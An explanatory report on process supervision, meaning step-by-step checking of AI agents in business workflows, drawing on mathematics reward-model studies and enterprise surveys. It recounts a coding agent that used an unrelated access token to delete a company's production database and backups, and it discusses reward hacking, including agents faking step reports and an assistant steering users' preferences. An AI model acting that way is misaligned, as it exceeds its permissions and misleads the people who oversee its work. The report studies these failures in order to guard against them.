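# Process supervision for enterprise AI agents: whether checking each step makes automated workflows trustworthy

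## What process supervision is and why companies might want it

Process supervision means training or checking an AI system by having people or other models judge each step it takes toward a result. In outcome supervision, the more familiar approach, they judge only the result. Researchers first compared the two on mathematics problems, where a step is a line in a worked solution. Interest has since spread to agents, which are large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that work through a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Businesses use agents for jobs such as answering customers, changing code and paying out money. A payment or a deletion can be harder to undo than a line of algebra.

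### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), its founder, Jer Crane, watched from his computer on 24 April 2026 as a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

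Crane describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send a single delete command to Railway, the company's cloud host. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway kept them in the same storage volume.

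PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the lost data had been recovered. The deletion could be reversed, but only by the host, Railway. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that deletions through the API took effect immediately, while those made in the web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions.

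A check on the final result would have shown Crane only that the database was gone. Checking each step could have stopped the run at several earlier points, including when the agent searched for a token outside the task and when it issued the delete command. But a simpler measure would also have been enough, either a token that could only manage domains or a confirmation that the agent could not complete by itself. Crane asks for both. Step checking is more useful when the agent needs the power to act but may use it wrongly, because permissions cannot rule out that error.

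### A refund in six steps

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and wants £40 back. The shop's procedure has six steps: read the request, verify the customer's identity, look up the order, check eligibility, issue the refund, and log it. In an agent's work, a *step* is one turn, consisting of its written reasoning and the message or tool call that follows. The *run* is the full record of steps and tool results on one task (papers also call this a *trajectory* or *trace*), and the *outcome* is the state of things at the end.

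Now suppose the agent skips the identity check. The customer happens to be genuine, and the £40 goes to the right card.

| Procedure | What the agent did | Step label |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Read it | Correct |
| Verify identity | Nothing | No step to label |
| Look up the order | Opened the order for an unverified person | Wrong |
| Check eligibility | Compared the delivery date with the returns window | Correct |
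| Issue the refund | Paid £40 at an unverified person's request | Wrong |
| Log it | Recorded the refund | Correct |

This run passes under outcome supervision because the right amount went to the right account and the log is complete. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, and here it finds two faults. A skipped check isn't a step that can be labeled, so the labels have to go on the actions that needed the check. The next person to write in may be an impostor, and if the agent skips the check again, it will pay them.

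Something similar happens on real benchmarks. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models as airline and retail service agents with simulated customers, on a test that scores the final state. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the test counted as successes contained a violation, depending on the model and the domain. These violations also include misstating the company's rules and leaving a customer's question unanswered, so the figures don't measure skipped identity checks alone. GPT-5, one of the three models tested, judged the runs for violations.

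Software can judge steps with a process reward model or an LLM judge. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step, usually after training on labelled examples, whereas an *outcome reward model* (ORM) scores the finished result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) turned PRM scores into one score per solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. If a PRM gives 0.98 to every sound step of the refund and 0.10 to each of the two faulty ones, the run in the table scores 0.98³ × 0.10², or about 0.009, and a run that follows all six steps scores 0.98⁶, or about 0.89. An ORM is trained only on how runs ended, so it may rate the two alike. An *LLM judge* is a general language model that receives the procedure and the run in its prompt and writes an assessment. It needs no labelled examples to start.

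Any of these scores is open to *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing the task better. An agent that earns points for closed tickets may learn to close them without resolving them. Scoring each step does not eliminate the problem, because if the judge relies on what the agent writes, writing "identity verified" raises the score even if the agent never called the identity tool.

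### Where step judgements go to work

A company can use judgements of individual steps to train the agent, choose among its attempts, or monitor it while it works. Good results in one use are weak evidence of good results in the others.

Training adjusts the agent towards steps that scored well. It can average out much of the random error in the labels, but the agent learns to exploit a consistent blind spot in the scorer. Choosing among attempts does not change the agent. In its usual form, *best-of-N selection*, the agent makes N attempts at a task and the system keeps the highest-scoring one, so the scorer only has to rank them correctly. Lightman and colleagues, working on mathematics, used the scores only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Selection is awkward for the shop because each attempt could send a customer a real payment. It would have to run the attempts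 on a copy of its systems, or let the agent propose several next steps and carry out one.

Companies can check an agent's steps during a run or audit them afterwards. A live check can stop an action before it goes through, but it has to be made without knowing what comes next. An audit can take the whole run into account but cannot prevent anything in it. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an auditing tool, AgentPex, that gave an airline-service run 85 out of 100 even though the run had earned full marks for its outcome. The run lost points partly because the agent cancelled a reservation and did not fetch it again to confirm that the change had gone through. That requirement came from a plan that AgentPex had predicted, so a manager might reasonably dispute the deduction.

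It also matters which part of a step the judge checks, since a step contains written reasoning and usually an action. In the mathematics studies the two are the same. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, note that the only actions in their problems are reasoning steps, though the same choice of supervision exists for any sequence of actions. They also warn that written reasoning may not reflect the model's internal process. For the shop, a judge can establish whether an identity check took place from the tool log, but not from the agent's statement about it. Some actions also can't be undone, whereas a model can backtrack from an error in a mathematical argument. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, give the examples of a mistaken email and a deleted file.

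### How errors compound

Long workflows make all this more pressing, for reasons of simple arithmetic. If each step comes out right with probability *p*, whatever happened before it, then *N* steps all come out right with probability

$$p^N.$$

If each step is right 99% of the time, the chance that a 50-step run contains no errors is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, so about two runs in five contain at least one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the chance of an error-free run falls below one half by 69 steps. The six-step refund has a 94% chance of being error-free, which still leaves about 59 flawed runs in every thousand. For 95% of 50-step runs to be error-free, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

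Real steps are not independent. The formula that always holds is

$$\Pr(\text{all } N \text{ steps correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} \Pr(\text{step } t \text{ correct} \mid \text{all earlier steps correct}),$$

and the conditional probabilities in it can differ a lot from an agent's average accuracy per step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) measured the difference on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks. Steps there tended to succeed or fail together, and multiplying the averages understated the chance of a clean run at every length beyond a few steps. The average includes steps taken after something had already gone wrong, which drag it down.

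Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, found a gap in the same direction on simulated business software. Across 19 models, the pass rate for chains of 20 subtasks was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the separate pass rates. Part of the gap may arise because the chains are designed with few links between subtasks, and the grader checks only the final result and the earlier results it depends on. A chain can therefore sometimes pass without all 20 subtasks succeeding. Wan and colleagues work for Postman, which sells tools for building APIs.

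Long runs remain risky. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first error. Harder tasks may explain some of this, since the errors were not assigned at random. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding, in which an error at one step doesn't make later errors more likely, a "useful null model", but suggests that runs tend to either go well or derail badly. If so, catching the first error is more useful than independent compounding implies, because it also prevents the errors that would have followed, which a check at the end of the run cannot do.

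### Why judge steps at all

One argument for process supervision is that step labels show where a run went wrong, which helps with training. Outcome supervision shows only that the run failed, so the training procedure has to infer which step caused the failure. Lightman and colleagues call this credit assignment and point out that it gets harder as problems do, because if most attempts contain an error somewhere, another "failed" label adds little information. Suppose the shop's agent checks a customer's identity properly but then misreads the returns window in step four and refuses a valid refund. Step labels would count against step four, while an outcome label would count against the whole run, including the identity check.

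Step labels add more when the final result reveals less about the steps. Uesato and colleagues trained reward models only on whether final answers were right, yet the models' scores agreed more with people's step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels (77%). They attributed this partly to the subject, since wrong steps in arithmetic seldom lead to a right answer, and they expected the two kinds of feedback to diverge more in other subjects. They do diverge in the refund procedure. Most customers are who they say they are, so an agent that skips the identity check still reaches the right result nearly every time, and the result gives almost no information about whether the check took place.

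The other argument is that step labels reward a way of working that people have examined and approved. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, made it in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Engineers, they write, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan and its parts, even though they hadn't seen similar telescopes succeed. One of their examples is an AI adviser on product launches and hiring. Outcome supervision would train it on business returns, favouring whatever looks good in hindsight. Process supervision would train it to imitate decisions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who would have AI tools to help evaluate them. A mixed version would use predicted returns only to choose between options the supervisor rates about equally.

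Their reasons are that outcomes for such decisions arrive late or never, and that a capable system under pressure to raise an outcome measure will eventually game it. Uesato and colleagues illustrate the second reason with an assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction, which can earn more reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action by itself, the assistant may still change users' preferences, but training does not encourage this because the action earns no reward for the later change.

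Their experiment also gives a small example of what happens when nobody approves the steps. A model trained only on final answers got about as many problems wrong as one trained on people's worked solutions (23.5% against 22.3%), but more of its correct answers contained a faulty step (19.8% against 11.4%). The human raters disagreed enough to make the faulty-step figures rough. In one solution, the first model correctly calculated how many face masks a man uses in two days but wrote that there are two days in a day.

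To approve a step, someone has to know what a good one looks like. Uesato and colleagues point to chip design as a case where this is hard, since software can optimise a layout for power and area, but judging each move would take detailed expert knowledge. Their rule of thumb is to supervise outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and the process otherwise. A shop with a written refund procedure is well placed to judge steps because the procedure already sets out what to look for.

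Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that the history of machine learning counts against process supervision. Training a whole system on one measure almost always improves that measure, and in computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. A year later, however, Lightman and colleagues found that a model trained on step labels picked out more correct final answers than one trained on outcome labels, though they wrote that nobody knew how far this would hold outside mathematics.

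## How companies build and check the agents they run

A company can train an agent on step labels only if it can adjust the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. It can check an agent's steps, or choose among its attempts, without changing the weights. The value of process supervision to a company therefore depends on how the company builds its agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, contains the most detailed evidence on how companies build agents, collected between April and November 2025.

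### What 20 teams and 86 survey responses show

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents handle work ranging from insurance claims to code migration. Fourteen teams had agents in full production, and six were running pilots. An online survey of people who build agents drew 306 responses, and the main results use the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so some figures come from far fewer than 86 answers.

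| What teams reported | Result | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Do not tune model weights | 14 of 20 | Interviewed teams |
| Use a model trained by reinforcement learning | 1 of 20 | Interviewed teams |
| Use closed models | 17 of 20 | Interviewed teams |
| Fix the workflow in advance | 16 of 20 | Interviewed teams |
| Have no benchmark | 15 of 20 | Interviewed teams |
| Run at most ten steps before user input | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
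| Accept response times of minutes or longer | 66% | 53 survey respondents |
| Use human checking | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
| Use LLM judges or similar checks | 52% | 31 survey respondents |

The researchers found their first teams through professional contacts and advertised the survey at events for agent builders, in an online course and on social media. They acknowledge that most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas, that company policies limited who could talk to them, and that the survey probably over-represents their own networks. They advise treating the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the work, not as estimates of how common each practice is. Even in a random sample, 31 answers would give the 74% figure for human checking a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The main results also leave out abandoned agents, so they can't show that short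 runs or human checks made the others succeed.

The wording of the questions also affects what the figures mean. According to the paper's abstract, 74% of the systems "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the survey asked people to tick every method that gave them confidence in their system's output. About 23 of the 31 therefore use human checking, but it may not be their main method. The ten-step figure of 68% comes from a question about how many steps an agent can take before it needs input from its user. If the refund agent asks a customer for an order number, the reply counts as user input, although the customer isn't checking anything. The figure therefore shows how far agents run alone, but is weak evidence of how often anyone reviews their work.

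Short runs limit the compounding of errors. If each step is 99% accurate and errors are independent, a ten-step run is entirely correct about 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for a fifty-step run. Fixed workflows also help, because a company that has laid out the steps in advance has already specified what a checker should look for. The insurance agent in the study always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, though it decides how to carry out each step.

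### Why few companies train their agents

Of the six interviewed teams that trained models, five used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples, and three of those did so only for some clients. The sixth, in biomedical research, used a model trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned from scores on its own attempts. Step scores are best suited to reinforcement learning, where they can serve as the reward. They have a smaller role in supervised fine-tuning, such as helping to remove examples that contain a faulty step. Three teams told Pan and colleagues that they planned to adopt reinforcement learning later.

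One reason for the reluctance to fine-tune is that the changes to a model's weights don't carry over to its successor. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that PayPal fine-tuned a small, fast model for its shopping agent during internal testing, and accuracy improved, but not enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, because the work takes a specialist team that has to start again with each new model.

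Changing models takes a lot of work even for companies that don't train any. Marshall reports an October 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system within the past year. Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and 45% said either that performance dropped and the application needed rework or that the company went back to the old model.

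Step checkers probably have the same problem. Pan and colleagues found in interviews that prompts and evaluations also become fitted to one model's behaviour, and one team kept old models running because newer ones broke its workflows. A process reward model trained on the old agent's mistakes may miss the new agent's, so a company would have to retest it each time it changed the agent's model, though that is still less work than retraining the agent.

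Effort and data are the other obstacles. Teams working on insurance claims and on diagnosing outages spent months collecting and labelling data just to test their agents, and labelling every step would take longer. Two teams saw no need for training because off-the-shelf models already worked well enough. Companies can train closed models only as far as the provider allows, and the provider may withhold part of the written reasoning that a step judge would read. The three teams with open models chose them because closed ones cost too much at high volume or regulation barred the teams from sharing data.

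Three of the four interviewed teams with strict limits on response time had tuned their models, a higher share than among the other teams. Four teams are too few to establish a pattern, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, but a small tuned model is a plausible solution when a large one is too slow.

The interviews suggest that few firms can train on step labels for now. Only one team in 20 was using the kind of training that relies mainly on step scores.

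### When the outcome comes late

Coding agents get quick feedback, since software can compile their code and run tests on it. Most of the other agents in the study don't get this quick feedback. The insurance team learns that its agent has made a mistake only after the company loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. By then it may be hard to tell which step caused it.

Under Uesato and colleagues' rule of thumb, a company should supervise the process for this work because it has no quick and reliable measure of success. But the delay in measuring success also makes step labels harder to trust. In mathematics, researchers can test a step scorer by checking whether the solutions it prefers reach the right answer. To run the same test, an insurer has to wait for the consequences or pay experts to judge the cases.

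Few of the interviewed teams are ready for either. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on live users. Of the five teams with benchmarks, one had built its own from scratch with expert labels, and the others had assembled theirs from material such as test cases, logs and support tickets. Even these benchmarks would not be enough to test a step checker, because that requires runs with the faulty steps marked. To use process supervision, most companies would first need to build a test set for the checker.

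### Room for selection and live checks

Most companies have time for step checks. In the survey, 66% of systems can take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that can work in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches. If a judge took five seconds per step, checking ten steps would add 50 seconds. That would be too slow for the voice agents in the study, which have to keep up with human conversation.

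Cost may not rule out several attempts at a task either. Teams using the most powerful models said that running them cost very little compared with the time of the clinicians and engineers who would otherwise do the work. Best-of-N selection also requires that attempts have no side effects, which is harder to achieve. Six of the interviewed teams restrict their agents to reading data, and three run them in a sandbox, a copy of the system isolated from the live one. An agent that only diagnoses outages can write five reports and submit the best, but the refund agent would need a sandbox to avoid issuing refunds during its trial attempts.

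Live checking is closest to what companies already do. At one team, the agent recommends a fix for an outage and an engineer carries it out. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also used human reviewers. In the insurance team and a team supporting cloud engineers, the judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the low-scoring responses plus a random sample of the rest. A rule like this, which decides which cases or steps go to a person, is called a *review rule*. Without the random sample, the experts would not see errors in high-scoring responses.

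However, these judges score responses, which may come after several steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for checking earlier, on the grounds that reviewing outputs misses some errors and that nobody can list all of a flexible agent's possible action sequences beforehand, let alone test them at a price most companies could pay. Someone or something therefore has to assess the agent while it works. This is a good argument for live checks, but it doesn't show that people or models can do them well.

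Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the model provider's API. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests the difference is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

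Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also supervise it differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who have had 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. An automated step judge could take over some of the approvals they stop doing.

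A review rule that held back only irreversible tool calls would rarely stop the agent, since Anthropic classed just 0.8% of the calls that way. But those calls are hard to recognise. Crane, for one, did not know that the token his agent found could delete storage. Anthropic's own model, Claude, also made the classifications without information about how customers' wider systems worked. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the irreversible share may be quite different in a company whose agents mostly send emails or payments.

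### Acting on automated checks alone

If automated checks were good enough, companies could let agents act with no person involved. VentureBeat has asked companies about letting agents deploy code or system changes to production based on automated evaluations. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allowed this for certain changes or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. Over the same period, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

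The August survey had 140 respondents. About 16% of them worked at organisations without autonomous agents, so the 56% figure is based on roughly 118 people. It also includes both current practice and plans. Only 32% already allowed such changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

The drop may be partly due to differences in who answered. The two surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and the August group contained more people with the final say on AI purchases. Plumb points out that the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger presence in August doesn't explain the drop. But a month is very little time for so many companies to revise their engineering plans, and other differences between the two groups could still explain it.

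*The agent evaluation gap* (2026), an earlier VentureBeat survey of 157 enterprises, fits the more cautious reading. Two-thirds allowed release on automated evaluation alone or were working towards it, but only one in twenty fully trusted such evaluation. Companies have reason for doubt, since 61% of respondents in the August survey whose organisations test before deployment said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then failed a customer in the past year. A company with hundreds of releases needs only one such failure to count, so 61% isn't a failure rate. The published results also don't separate evaluations that examine steps from those that score final answers, so they can't show whether step checks would make companies more willing to remove the human.

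IT managers are wary too. Kobie (2026), in *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*, reports a survey by Riverbed, which sells IT monitoring software. About 90% of the managers and technology leaders surveyed wanted agents to run IT operations autonomously within two years, but 77% said their organisation did not want AI making operational decisions without human approval.

Opinion surveys carry more weight here than they should because there is little direct observation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that most earlier research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Accounts of individual companies help somewhat, though Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.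 At the utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electrical grid, and engineers review the results before making decisions. At DBS Bank, a chain of 70 to 80 specialised agents helps draft credit memos, and people are responsible for the final analysis. Even if each agent in a chain of 70 made only one decision, with 99% accuracy and independent errors, about half the memos would contain a mistake. A reviewer who saw only the finished memo would have to find the mistake there.

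## PRM800K: people label 800,000 steps of mathematics

Two studies of mathematics problems, in 2022 and 2023, are the main reason people came to expect step labels to work better than outcome labels. Research since 2025 has weakened that expectation, partly because mathematics suits step labelling unusually well.

### School problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They compared training on final answers with training on people's worked solutions, and also tested what reward models add. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the system chose the final answer by vote, either counting every solution equally or weighting each by a reward model's score.

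| Solution writer trained on | Weighting | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Worked solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

To train the PRM, people marked the first major mistake in each solution, which produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Replacing the ORM with the PRM lowered the share of right answers with a faulty step only from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference far smaller than the disagreement among raters. Most of the improvement came from training on worked solutions and from having a reward model of either kind. Worked solutions also took human effort, because a person had to write hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for each one, compared with one to four for a final answer.

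When the system could decline the 30% of problems on which its best solution scored lowest, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. A company could use a similar review rule, such as sending its lowest-scoring refunds to a person, if the scores were as informative for refunds.

### Building the dataset

Six months later, at OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems (the MATH benchmark) and far more labels. People read each solution line by line and labelled every step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it advances the solution. A neutral step meets the same standard but makes no progress, and every other step is negative. The neutral label let the researchers decide later how to treat ambiguous steps. Counting neutral steps as good rather than bad changed the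 final score by less than a percentage point.

Labellers stopped at the first negative step, partly to keep the comparison with outcome labels fair, since step labels then add only the location of the first mistake. Stopping there also limits the extra work, because without an answer key, labellers already have to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is right.

The full dataset, PRM800K, has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality-control items and steps that labellers couldn't complete, the researchers trained on about 800,000 labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a 30-question test, and the researchers later removed people whose work got worse. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method.

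The researchers deliberately chose mostly wrong solutions for people to label. A PRM learns little from obvious errors, so the researchers looked for *convincing wrong answers*, solutions that the current PRM rated highly but whose final answer was incorrect, which meant the PRM had misjudged at least one step. They collected most of the data in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. In the full dataset, 14% of the solutions reach the right answer, although 73% of the steps are correct.

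One error that the finished PRM missed shows how plausible such solutions can be. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts five favourable outcomes out of 30 and answers 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour she moved, and he can return either one, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

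Lightman and colleagues estimate that labelling convincing wrong answers is about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions, so roughly 40 labels give the same benefit as 100. The saving is plausible, but they measured it only in a simulation, where the large PRM replaced human labellers and supervised smaller models. In the same simulation, retraining the model that chose the solutions, as the researchers had done when building PRM800K, was unstable and brought no gain.

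### What the labels bought

To test the reward models, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and let each method choose one. The PRM's choice had the right final answer on 78.2% of problems, the ORM's on 72.4%, and the majority vote on 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest problems, the ORM got slightly worse with more solutions, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scores too highly.

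The two reward models were trained on different solutions, with about ten times as many for the ORM, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They trained small reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels, which again came from the large PRM. Models trained on step labels performed better at every dataset size. The researchers also suggest that Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference because a small number of step labels performs about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and the advantage appears with scale.

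The PRM's lead held on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where it scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. This is good evidence that step labels help a system pick right answers in mathematics and nearby subjects. It is weaker evidence that the steps were right, because a chosen solution counted as a success whenever its final answer was right. The shop needs to know whether the agent checked the customer's identity, and this kind of test would not measure that.

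### From algebra to refunds

In mathematics, the researchers had clear steps, known answers, attempts without side effects, and errors that a reader can find in the text. Of these four conditions, the refund workflow best meets the first, clear steps. Lightman and colleagues had to train their model to write one step per line, but an agent's turns are already separate, and the shop's procedure lists what they should contain.

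A bigger problem is that the researchers relied on known answers to select solutions for labelling, help the labellers and grade the results. A refund usually ends correctly even when the agent skips the identity check, so a search for convincing wrong answers would miss such runs, and the PRM's training data would include few examples of the fault that matters most. The shop would have to pick runs for labelling another way, for example by searching the logs for payments with no identity check before them.

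The test itself can't be run on live systems because the agent's actions have side effects. If the agent made 1,860 successful attempts at the £40 kettle refund, it would pay out £74,400. Side effects also weaken the case for stopping at the first error. In a proof, whatever follows a mistake is usually worthless, so labelling it adds little. In the refund, the agent first goes wrong by opening the order for an unverified person, but it does more harm later by paying that person. A labeller who followed the PRM800K rule would stop at the first error and never label the payment.

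Finally, anyone who knows some probability can find the error in the coloured-balls solution by reading it. But a labeller checking an agent's message also needs the tool log, the order record and the company's rules to tell whether a customer is genuine or the kettle arrived within the returns window.

Correct answers and sound reasoning also go together more closely in mathematics than in some other tasks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that recent models working on MATH problems very rarely got the answer right and the reasoning wrong, or the reverse. It then had models judge which of two responses people had preferred and explain why. Correct verdicts came with flawed explanations at rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model. These rates may be too high, because another model graded the explanations by their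 similarity to human ones, and a different explanation can still be sound. But such a large gap between mathematics and preference judgements suggests that checking outcomes is a poor substitute for checking reasoning in some kinds of judgement.

### DeepSeek drops step scores

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists PRMs among the approaches that failed early in the project, for three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since labels from models may be poor and labels from people don't scale. Training against a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining the PRM to counter this takes more computing power.

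DeepSeek rewarded the model by fixed rules instead. Software compared mathematics answers with the known result and ran code against tests, and a smaller rule covered the format of the response. Trained on these rewards alone, a first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a demanding American school competition. So a model can learn to reason well in mathematics without any step labels. Good step labels might still have helped further, and DeepSeek cautions that its failures with PRMs don't mean PRMs can't work.

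DeepSeek's objection conflicts with PRM800K less than it seems to, because Lightman and colleagues used their PRM only to select solutions. Training gives a model thousands of chances to learn what the scorer overrates. *Stop Summation* (2025), for example, describes a model that learned from PRM scores to produce thinking steps without solving the problem. DeepSeek's objection also applies to learned ORMs, which the company avoided for reasoning tasks too.

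The objection about defining steps has little force for the shop, because its procedure defines them. The objection about judging steps is also weaker wherever a log shows whether a step was done correctly. Reward hacking remains a serious risk if the shop trains its agent on the scores. DeepSeek did use learned reward models for tasks such as writing, where no rule could check the result, but it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

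The 2025 survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* describes PRIME, a method that derives step scores from outcome labels alone, so people don't need to label the steps. PRIME can also update the PRM while the main model trains, which is meant to limit reward hacking.

### Fourteen fields

Outside mathematics, the PRM's advantage in choosing answers largely disappeared. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained four kinds of reward model on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law, health, business and engineering. The four were a *discriminative* and a *generative* version of both the ORM and the PRM. Discriminative models output a score directly, while generative ones write an assessment before giving a verdict. All four started from the same base model, learned from solutions to the same 5,750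 questions, and were tested on 2,063 others.

The table shows how often each method chose the right answer from 16 attempts, for two of the five models that wrote solutions.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B's solutions | SmolLM3-3B's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.2% | 48.4% |
| Discriminative ORM | 65.4% | 61.1% |
| Discriminative PRM | 65.6% | 60.3% |
| Generative ORM | 70.0% | 65.3% |
| Generative PRM | 64.3% | 59.7% |

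The discriminative models performed about equally well, and the generative ORM was clearly the best. But when Lee and colleagues trained on PRM800K and tested on mathematics, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, so the 2023 result still holds for that subject.

Their first explanation is length. A PRM has to combine many scores, and each has some error. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is correct given that the earlier steps are, and $\hat u_t$ the PRM's estimate. If the PRM multiplies its estimates over $T$ steps, the error in the logarithm of the total score is

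$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\log \hat u_t - \log u_t).$$

Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the minimum average variance of the error per step and $2k\rho$ allows for errors on nearby steps that partly cancel. The expected squared error therefore grows at least in proportion to length. Suppose the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 each. Over ten steps the total has a standard deviation of about 0.32, and over 50 steps about 0.71, enough to double or halve the score.

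An ORM makes one estimate for the whole solution, and Lee and colleagues derive a limit on its error that doesn't depend on length. But they assume that the variance of the error has such a limit, which is most of what they set out to show. Their proof for PRMs also concerns multiplied step scores, whereas the main experiments used the lowest step score. The measurements are more persuasive than the proofs. Both kinds of PRM lost accuracy relative to the ORMs as solutions got longer.

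A model also has more chances to correct itself in a long solution. In 15% of the solutions in a mathematics test set, at least one step was wrong but the final answer was right. PRMs did particularly badly on these because they were trained on data that counts everything after the first error as wrong. They would have the same problem with an agent that opens the wrong order, notices and goes back.

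The second explanation is label noise. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, but a language model labelled those in the 14 fields. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels at random, the discriminative PRM's accuracy fell sharply. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of changing the subject from the effect of changing the labeller. When they replaced about 60% of the machine labels with ones from a different model, the discriminative PRM's score rose by one percentage point, still well short of the generative ORM's. Labels from lawyers or doctors might help more, but the study didn't test them.

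The generative PRM also lost a larger share of its training data than the generative ORM, but this explains little of the gap. Its training examples were written assessments, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with the step labels. This filter kept 28% of the solutions, compared with 51% for the generative ORM, and was most likely to remove long ones. A looser filter kept 46% but raised the score by only 0.6 points.

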